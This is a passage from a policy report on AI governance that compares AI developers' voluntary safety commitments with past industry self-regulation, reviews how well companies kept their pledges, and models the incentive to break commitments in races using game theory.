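King and Lenox then ran a stricter test that controlled for any fixed differences between companies, such as a habit of reporting emissions more carefully, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this test is weak because it relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Overall, the study found no sign that membership helped and some uncertain evidence that it hurt.

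The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After Responsible Care began, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two. When King and Lenox compared individual facilities instead of companies, members' reductions also sped up, but only by about half as much as non-members'. This may be because campaigners turned their attention to companies outside the programme, in which case Responsible Care drew pressure away from the companies that had promised to improve.

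The study measured only emissions, so members may have done better at preventing accidents or training customers. The programme also achieved one of its aims. After it began, an accident at one chemical company did much less damage to the share prices of the others, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. Investors were reassured even though members had not cut their emissions any faster than their competitors.

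The association later made the programme stricter. In 2002 it told a student newspaper that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). According to a federal report cited by the Tuck School, where King later worked, the research contributed directly to the reform (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). If so, a public reporting law made it possible to show that a voluntary programme was failing, and the industry then strengthened it.

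### A medicine poisons its patients

In 1937 American law did not require companies to test new drugs for safety before selling them. That June a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for bacterial infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and sent out 633 shipments.

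Diethylene glycol is a poison, and it killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. The American Medical Association, a private body, identified the poison in its own laboratory and warned the public. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the rest, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons.

The FDA could seize the medicine only because its name made the label false. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the word "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to act. The firm's owner said there had been no error in manufacture and denied any responsibility. The harm to a company's reputation from selling poison should have been a strong reason to test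 the medicine, but it was not enough in this case.

Congress had been considering a stronger drug law for five years. Most of the arguments were over by 1937, but the bill had stalled. The deaths revived it and changed its drug provisions (FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*). President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

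The 1938 law shows that a legislature can require safety testing without an industry promise to copy, which is good evidence against the strong form of the dependence claim. The law needed a reliable testing method, which scientists had already supplied, but not the consent of drug companies. Ballentine notes that a few simple experiments on animals would have revealed the poison, and that medical journals had already published evidence of it. For the most serious risks from AI, legislators have far fewer reliable testing methods to draw on.

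### What the successes had in common

| Case | Who could check | What strained the restraint | Did it hold? | Link to formal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976 | Other scientists, through publications; later the NIH as funder | Protests from researchers and the first commercial interest | Yes, for the seven months until Asilomar | Led directly to NIH guidelines, but to no federal statute |
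| Nuclear testing, 1958 to 1963 | Each side's instruments, except for small underground tests | Military pressure and the dispute over inspections | For almost three years | A partial treaty two years after the collapse |
| Nuclear power, from 1979 | INPO's inspectors, with the NRC behind them | Resistance from some operators, and now from start-ups | Largely | The regulator already existed |
| Chemicals, from 1989 | The companies themselves; outsiders only through compulsory emissions data | No penalty for doing little | Members improved no faster than non-members | The reporting law came first |
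| Medicines, 1937 to 1938 | Nobody, before sale | There was no industry-wide promise to strain | Not applicable | A statute followed the deaths |

Recombinant DNA is the only one of these cases in which a promise came first and led to the rules. In nuclear power and chemicals, the government was already involved, and the voluntary schemes relied on it. The NRC gave INPO's inspectors their authority, and compulsory reporting let outsiders judge Responsible Care.

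The moratorium on recombinant DNA and the nuclear operators' institute are the two informal schemes that worked well. In both, an outside body could punish a breach. The NIH could cut off a laboratory's funding, and the NRC could close a plant. Responsible Care had no such body, and King and Lenox suggest that this is why it failed. They propose that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to be fair and know enough to tell who is cheating.

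Restraint also required fairly little sacrifice in both successful cases. Biologists lost a few months, but competitors could not use that time to take their customers. Most nuclear operators were regulated monopolies, so they could spend more on safety without losing business to less careful operators. The 1963 treaty lasted for a similar reason, since governments could still test underground. By contrast, during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, each side feared that the other was gaining on it.

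Five cases are too few to show which of these features mattered most, especially since the features tend to occur together. We also can't know what would have happened in the 1970s without the moratorium. Hatz gives the same warning about the nuclear studies she reviews, many of which draw lessons from a single episode.

### Where AI differs

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that voluntary safety schemes can serve an important function for frontier AI because they draw on developers' expertise. How far this is true depends on how closely AI resembles the industries where such schemes worked.

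The small number of developers is encouraging. Six companies signed the September 2026 accord, fewer than the 26 nuclear operators that INPO was inspecting in 2011 and far fewer than the 1,500 chemical companies. According to Lawfare, every major frontier laboratory except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management among its members, but the Forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. At present it therefore looks more like Responsible Care than like INPO. A small group is also less of an advantage if it leaves out developers abroad, as France's bomb test in 1960 showed.

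Commercial stakes are much less favourable. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers, and a delay of a few months can lose them a lead. It is also less clear that a serious accident at one developer would harm the others. It might bring strict regulation on all of them, as nuclear operators feared, but it might also send customers to whichever rival seemed safer. No AI law makes developers share the cost of one another's accidents as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor operators.

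AI is also changing faster. Wildeford points out that aviation had decades to turn voluntary standards into law. Even the two years between Berg's letter and the NIH guidelines would now span several generations of models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares AI with clinical trials and civil aviation, and finds both analogies imperfect. AI capabilities change so quickly that audits before release must keep adapting, and experts disagree more about what to measure than they do about a clinical result or an aircraft's fitness to fly.

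Researchers disagree most about verification. Hatz lists the usual objections to nuclear comparisons, including that software is intangible, that private companies control most AI development, and that governments lack the shared view of the danger they had after Hiroshima. But large concentrations of chips are easier to detect than software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that, if past trends continue, the largest training runs in 2030 will use 5 gigawatts of power and the equivalent of tens of millions of H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. Mauricio Baker, in a study Hatz reviews, argues that AI treaties might be about as verifiable as nuclear ones if they focused on chips.

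Like the test ban, such a treaty might cover only what governments can detect. It could limit very large training runs but leave out research on more efficient methods. Developers would then have a reason to move their effort into that research, as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. The result could be worse than in 1963, because an underground test releases little fallout, whereas a model trained on fewer chips may be just as dangerous as one trained on many. Hatz also notes that once someone releases a model's weights, other people can copy them without the hardware that trained it, a problem with no nuclear parallel.

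A last resort, as in the history of medicines, is to wait for a disaster and then legislate. Wildeford gives the further example of Pennsylvania, which passed its first dam safety law after a dam at Austin collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. He doubts that AI developers and governments can rely on learning this way, because the first large failure might be global or impossible to contain. Smaller failures could serve as warnings, as long as someone outside the company learns of them.

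## How far companies keep their commitments

American law made factories report their emissions, so researchers could show that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, was not cutting pollution. No law requires comparable reporting on most of what AI developers have promised, so outsiders rely mainly on the companies' own publications and what employees tell reporters.

### Scoring the White House promises

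The most comprehensive assessment covers the White House commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Fifteen had signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text that they could mark yes or no. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described. News reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers independently marked all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

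One indicator, for example, is whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights. Anthropic earned the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had one. Amazon did not, because the researchers found no evidence of a programme covering Nova, its main model. A company can therefore score zero for publishing something inadequate or for publishing nothing.

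The average score was 53 per cent in the current version of the paper and 52 per cent in the published abstract. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar marks | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
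| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. Its abstract gives an average of 17 per cent for weight security, with 11 companies at zero, while its detailed table gives 23 per cent, with ten at zero. The whole difference is due to Palantir, which is listed among the zeros in the paper's summary but has full marks in the table. On either count, most signatories had not publicly shown that they were doing anything specific to protect their weights.

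Some of those zero scores are less worrying than they look. Several signatories mostly used other companies' models and had few weights of their own to protect. Meta, which also scored zero, was giving away the weights of its main models at the time. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their security in detail. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

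The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored much higher than those that signed that September, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the July group's business. If so, the high scores partly reflect what these companies would have done anyway. For instance, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have done without a commitment because it advertises their products.

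### Disclosure is a rough guide to conduct

A company's score can understate its compliance if it keeps a promise without saying so publicly. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports, required companies to publish anything about their models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models. Another company might have briefed officials privately and been unable to disclose it.

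A score can also make a company's conduct look better than it is. Anthropic received all four points for watermarking because it generated no images or audio to mark. Without those points, its score would fall from 80 to 77 per cent, and the effect would be larger for a company with fewer points elsewhere. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

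More seriously, a document can describe a test without showing how well the company carried it out. OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming, but in 2024 an OpenAI insider told the Washington Post that the company had rushed GPT-4o's internal testing through in a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the insider said, as quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners. Researchers cannot tell from OpenAI's publications alone which account is correct.

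Vague wording adds to the uncertainty. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer that OpenAI's programme of rewards for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models, which he considered a breach. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on the same commitment a few months later. OpenAI may have changed its programme in between, or the two assessments may have applied different standards to a commitment that didn't specify any. Stein-Perlman thought a scheme excluding many model flaws "arguably complies".

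When it is unclear whether a company has kept a commitment, the company decides in its own favour. Meta, for example, said that it had met the commitment to share information about risks by publishing material on its models that was already publicly available. Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report on what they did about each item six months after making a commitment. They praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its actions on each of its promises. The company is still assessing itself on such a page, but critics can dispute its specific claims.

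### Who met the Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 is easier to check, because it had a deadline and the frameworks are public. At least eight of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul kept it. Three already had frameworks, and five published theirs in time. METR's March 2025 list of published policies also includes Cohere and Naver. By late 2025 at least twelve companies had a framework, more than twice as many as at the start of the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

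xAI's framework was a draft that applied only to future models. The company said it would finish a revised version within three months, and The Midas Project pointed out in May 2025 that it had missed that date too. The finished version appeared in August.

Two signatories that still develop leading models, Mistral and Z.ai, had published no framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral is the most prominent European developer, and Z.ai signed in Seoul under its old name, Zhipu.ai. Neither seems to have suffered for it. The Seoul text set no penalty and assigned no one to follow up with late companies.

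### The 2026 review

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, concluded that the leading developers were retreating from earlier commitments. According to its *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators. They used company documents, benchmark results and press reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

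The four companies retreated from their commitments in different ways. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one that depends partly on its competitors. OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to rivals. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Meta also backed away from its own pause commitments. One reviewer saw a common pattern in which developers need not apply their rules strictly when competitors do not apply similar ones.

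Amending a promise before it applies is not a breach in the ordinary sense. Measures of adherence can miss such changes entirely, because a company may fully keep the weakened promise.

The grades were low. The table gives each company's overall score on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Signed in Seoul | Had a framework by June 2026 |
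|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Yes | No |

xAI had a framework and still scored lower overall than two companies without one. The reviewers said that no procedure at xAI connected crossing a threshold to a decision about releasing the model. On that view xAI had met the letter of the Seoul deadline and got little safety from it.

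The scores warrant some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several panel members share its concerns. Two indicators reward companies for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reject that statement and still keep every promise it had made. The individual grades are also confidential, so readers can't tell how much the seven experts disagreed.

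Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their weights, because customers of such developers add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

The finding about weakened pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare two versions of a public document. The institute exaggerates the finding a little in its summary, where it writes that "reviewers" thought the four companies' changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the body of the report, those words come from one reviewer and refer only to Anthropic.

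### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years, which looks unusually precise for a safety commitment.

The promise was less demanding than it looked. The words "to date" based it on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as that total grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and 1,600 in 2027, the promised 20 units would be just over 1 per cent of the 2027 total. The wording also allowed the company to delay most of the promised use until the fourth year.

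In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI disbanded the team. Days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

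OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its other research groups. When US senators asked about the promise that summer, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company had always intended the 20 per cent of computing power for safety work across OpenAI, not for a single team. The 2023 announcement doesn't fit this explanation very well, because it assigned the computing power to aligning superintelligence, whereas safety work across a company can include filters and abuse monitoring that its products need anyway.

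OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it is keeping its promise of computing power, and the four years do not end until July 2027. The team that was supposed to use the computing power lasted less than a year. OpenAI could still keep the promise as written, but evidence from people who worked there suggests that this is unlikely.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms.

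On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that had no such list. In the new version, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a blog post the same day, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They also argued that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

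Google did not break its pledge on weapons by withdrawing it, because the 2018 principles had said that the company would be willing to adapt its approach as it learned. However, Google explained the withdrawal mostly by citing rivals and geopolitics, the pressures that the pledge was supposed to withstand, and said little about what it had learned about weapons.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

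Anyone who had kept a copy of the old page could see Google's change, and reporters wrote about it the same day. OpenAI's shortfall became public only because people who had worked there talked about it ten months after the promise.

### Who can notice a breach

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part test of accountability taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens: someone must be able to see what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to make it justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. At AI companies these abilities usually belong to different people.

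Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee its policy. Someone in that position can read test results before a release and ask why a team skipped a step, but they work for the executives who want the release. At OpenAI, leaders can overrule the internal safety group. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

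A board can dismiss those executives, so it is formally the most powerful internal check, but it depends largely on them for information. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board in 2022, later said that its members learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A board in that position could hardly have checked whether the company had tested the product as promised. Some frameworks give the board no role in deployment decisions. The institute's reviewers noted that Meta's gives its board no power over deployment.

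Ordinary employees are the most likely to notice a quiet breach, because they run the tests and request the chips. Whether they tell anyone else depends on how safe they feel. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026, although Google DeepMind and Meta gave the institute some details of theirs. The better policies let staff report anonymously and cover violations of the safety framework. They are much weaker on what happens after a report, and even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating one.

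A good whistleblowing policy may not protect anyone in practice. The reviewers rated Meta's policy as reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. OpenAI had similar agreements until May 2024, when press coverage led it to release former staff from them. Before then, a departing employee who wanted to report a broken promise risked losing valuable shares. California's SB 53 now protects some safety staff who report serious dangers, but a research team's shortage of computing power would probably not count as one.

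Journalists depend on employees to tell them about broken commitments. They can protect a source and publish an account that the company disputes, as the Washington Post and Fortune did in 2024, and the embarrassment can be a real penalty. But they can't demand documents, and they rarely get enough data to show how common a lapse is. Their stories also come disproportionately from companies whose staff are willing to talk, so a company with no such stories may be keeping its promises or may have more discreet employees.

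Outside reviewers who work from public material, like Wang and colleagues, can compare many companies by the same criteria and notice when a document changes, but they have to trust that the documents are accurate. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful and calls this a significant limitation. Evaluators with inside access, such as METR at Anthropic, can check such reports against internal records, but the company usually sets the terms of the review and sometimes pays for it. The institute's reviewers found that almost no developer had secured a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using one model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it, so any promise about internal use would have gone unchecked during that period.

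Promises like OpenAI's 20 per cent may soon be easier to check. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with access to the records of who used which chips could check such a promise in a way that no reporter can. The auditor would still need a definition of safety research, which the company would need to have written down before the audit began.

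## Why competition gives a reason to break a commitment

Four leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause, partly because rivals might not pause. A company that expects its rivals to break their commitments has a reason to break its own, and it may have that reason even if it expects them to keep theirs. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this reasoning precise and shows what could change the company's incentives.

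### A single round

Suppose companies A and B have each promised to finish a set of safety tests before releasing a model. Each must decide whether to keep its promise without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's payoff in each case, a number that stands for everything A cares about, including profit, reputation and the risk of an accident. B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

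| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | R = 6 | S = 0 |
| A breaks its promise | T = 10 | P = 2 |

The letters stand for temptation (T), reward (R), punishment (P) and sucker's payoff (S). A does best by releasing early while B is testing, and worst by testing while B takes its customers. The numbers are invented, but the argument for a single round depends only on their order, T > R > P > S.

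If B keeps its promise, A gets 10 by breaking its own and 6 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 2 by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking its promise, whatever it expects B to do, and B can reason the same way about A. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both break their promises and get 2 each, although each would have got 6 if both had kept them.

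This can happen even if neither company is reckless and both sincerely prefer a world in which everyone tests. Anthropic made a similar collective-action argument when it rewrote its pause commitment. The promise makes no difference because announcing it changes none of the four numbers. A penalty worth more than 4 for breaking the promise would change the result, since each company would then do better by keeping it, whatever the other did. The fines in California's SB 53 are probably too small to outweigh even a short lead.

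### Repeated rounds

Developers release one model after another, so a company that breaks a promise today may suffer for it later. Suppose two companies each keep their promise until they detect a breach by the other, then stop cooperating for good. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company puts on the next round compared with the present one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

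A company that always keeps its promise gets R in every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A company that breaks its promise gets T once, and then P in every later round because its rival has stopped cooperating:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Keeping the promise pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), which rearranges to:

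δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the numbers above, the bound is 4/8, or 0.5. At 0.5, keeping the commitment and cheating both give a total of 12. At 0.9, a company gets 60 by keeping the commitment and 28 by cheating. The numerator is what a company gains by cheating, so when that gain is larger, companies need more patience to keep the commitment. If T were 20 instead of 10, the bound would rise to about 0.78.

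Meeting the bound makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each company expects the other to cheat, both will cheat in every round, and neither can do better by being honest alone.

Cooperation also depends on the companies not knowing which round is the last. If they know, neither has future cooperation to protect in that round, so both cheat. Nothing they do in the round before can prevent this, so they cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A race with a known finishing line would have this problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote when all three were at OpenAI, points out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead.

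### Slow detection

So far, a rival has noticed a breach after one round. Suppose it takes k rounds instead. The cheat now collects T for k rounds before its payoff drops to P:

T(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) + δᵏP / (1 − δ)

Comparing this with R / (1 − δ) gives a condition of the same form as before:

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The right-hand side is still 0.5, so if detection takes three rounds, δ must be at least the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79.

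The race may also end, either because one company builds a system so capable that later rounds no longer matter or because a government takes over. If each round has a 30 per cent chance of being the last, a company with δ = 0.9 should value a payoff in the next round at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of the same payoff now. The table shows δᵏ for both cases, and the promise can hold only where δᵏ is at least 0.5.

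| Effective weight on the next round | Breach found after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the race continues) | 0.90, holds | 0.81, holds | 0.73, holds |
| 0.63 (30% chance of ending each round) | 0.63, holds | 0.40, fails | 0.25, fails |

A belief that the race will be over soon weakens promises in two ways. It lowers the value of future cooperation, and it means inspection must be much faster for a promise to hold. At 0.9, a promise could hold with an inspection delay of six rounds, but at 0.63 it cannot hold with a delay of two.

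An inspector in this model doesn't need any power to punish, because the threat of losing the rival's cooperation deters breaches. The inspector only needs to reduce k by detecting breaches sooner, which favours continuous monitoring over occasional audits. If a round lasts a month and an auditor visits once a year, a breach could go unnoticed for twelve rounds, and δ would have to be at least 0.94 for cooperation to hold. METR's study of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks, which is quick for work of that depth, but a developer could still cheat for nearly three monthly rounds in that time.

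The rival also has to learn the result, because a confidential report to the company that broke its promise does not change k. The nuclear operators' institute, INPO, let operators learn one another's results without informing the public, by showing their chief executives a ranking of the plants.

Inspectors need to be accurate as well as fast, because one false alarm would end cooperation permanently under the rule assumed here. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can stop errors and misunderstandings from causing distrust to escalate. But a company that knows its rival will forgive a first breach has less reason to avoid one.

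### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

An inspector might also reveal how capable a rival's models are, which could make the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race between teams that can win by skimping on safety. Each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI does not work, the result is a disaster that every team values at zero.

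A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2, and nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. If a team cuts its safety from 1 by a small amount, x, its chance of winning rises by x/2. But the cut also adds a risk x of disaster if the team wins, and the team already had an even chance of winning, so its expected loss is x/2. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

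If each team knows only its own skill, weaker teams cut safety to compensate, and the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper give a one-in-three chance of disaster. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the chance is 5/12, or about 42 per cent. The leading team then bases its precautions on the size of its lead, and takes almost none if it is only just ahead.

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, but it is sometimes lower when they know everyone's skill than when they know only their own. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, for instance, the risk is 67 per cent when teams know everyone's skill and 78 per cent when they know only their own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also finds that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk. It can lower the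 risk because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

This result is compatible with the case for inspection because the two models concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams race once, make no promises and have no later round in which to respond to a breach. In the repeated game, the information that matters is whether a rival kept its word. An inspector could confirm that a company had finished its safety tests without revealing how well the model performed on them. Checking a promise to slow down without revealing the company's progress is harder, because the inspector has to measure that progress.

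### Voluntary promises with penalties

Han, who models AI races, and his co-authors have studied what happens when developers can choose whether to make a promise but face a penalty for breaking it. They started from the race described in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development is slower and costs more. Unsafe developers move faster, but if they win, they may lose everything in an accident.

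The temptation to cheat depends on the chance of that accident. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) mainly considers a race with a large prize in which unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Its formulas give the following average payoffs per round.

| Chance of an accident | T | R | P | S | Result |
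|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 122 | 51 | 62 | 0.6 | Both developers do better if both race |
| 50% | 76 | 51 | 39 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 46 | 51 | 23 | 0.6 | Each prefers safety if the other is safe, but racing is the better bet at even odds |
| 90% | 15 | 51 | 8 | 0.6 | The same preference, and safety is the better bet at even odds |

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Without promises or penalties, unsafe behaviour spreads when the chance of an accident is below about 78 per cent. But when that chance is above 33 per cent, all the players would do better if everyone were safe. Promises could therefore help only when the chance of an accident is between 33 and about 78 per cent.

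They then let players agree to be safe before the race. An agreement takes effect only if both players accept it, and a player who breaks it loses speed. Either the other player imposes this penalty, losing some speed itself, or an outside institution does. A player who declines to agree can race without penalty.

When punishment slowed cheats much more than it slowed the punisher, the results were good at all levels of risk. At low risk, most players openly declined to promise and raced. At intermediate risk, the most successful players promised, kept their word and punished cheats. Their commitment was competitor-contingent, because they raced against anyone who would not promise. At high risk, players acted safely without an agreement. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some players promised to be safe and raced anyway.

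Most AI commitments look more like the case with weak punishment. The Seoul text, for example, sets no penalty, and a developer has no obvious way to slow down a rival that breaks its commitment. SB 53 comes closer to the case with an outside institution, but large developers can't opt out of it.

Han and colleagues' finding that racing is collectively preferred at low risk is also limited, because it counts only the developers' combined payoffs and leaves out harm to everyone else. In their model, an accident hurts only the developer that caused it. If a catastrophe also hurt careful developers and the public, the case for restraint would be stronger at every level of risk.

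### Perhaps caution is the better choice if others are cautious

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that a company gains by cheating an honest rival. If cheating is dangerous enough for the company that cheats, R may be greater than T, as in the last two rows of the table above. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone, so each hunter will wait for the stag if they trust the other to wait.

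Askell and colleagues leave open whether AI development is a collective action problem at all, and show how the answer depends on payoffs and trust. Let p be the probability that a company assigns to its rival keeping the promise. Keeping its own promise is worthwhile if:

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P

In a prisoner's dilemma, no value of p satisfies this condition, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. If T falls from 10 to 5, perhaps because a rushed model might ruin the company that releases it, and the other payoffs stay the same, the condition becomes 6p ≥ 5p + 2(1 − p), so p must be at least two-thirds. A company should then keep its promise if it is 70 per cent sure that its rival will do the same, but not if it is only 60 per cent sure.

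An informal commitment with no penalty for breaking it is worthless in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, but it may be enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt, because a believable announcement can raise p above the threshold. Companies could also lower the threshold. Askell and colleagues list four changes to payoffs that encourage cooperation: more to gain from cooperating together, less to lose from being the only one to cooperate, less to gain from cheating, and more to lose if everyone cheats.

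Repetition can also turn one of the two games into the other. With the original payoffs and an effective δ of 0.63, suppose each company either always cheats or keeps its promise until it detects a breach. Over the whole race, two honest companies get about 16.2 each and two cheats get 5.4 each. If only one cheats, it gets 13.4 and its victim gets 3.4. A company now does better by being honest if its rival is honest, and it needs to be only about 42 per cent confident that its rival will be. If detection takes three rounds, the lone cheat gets 21.6, and cheating is the better choice however confident a company is in its rival. By detecting breaches quickly, inspection can therefore make it reasonable for companies to trust each other.

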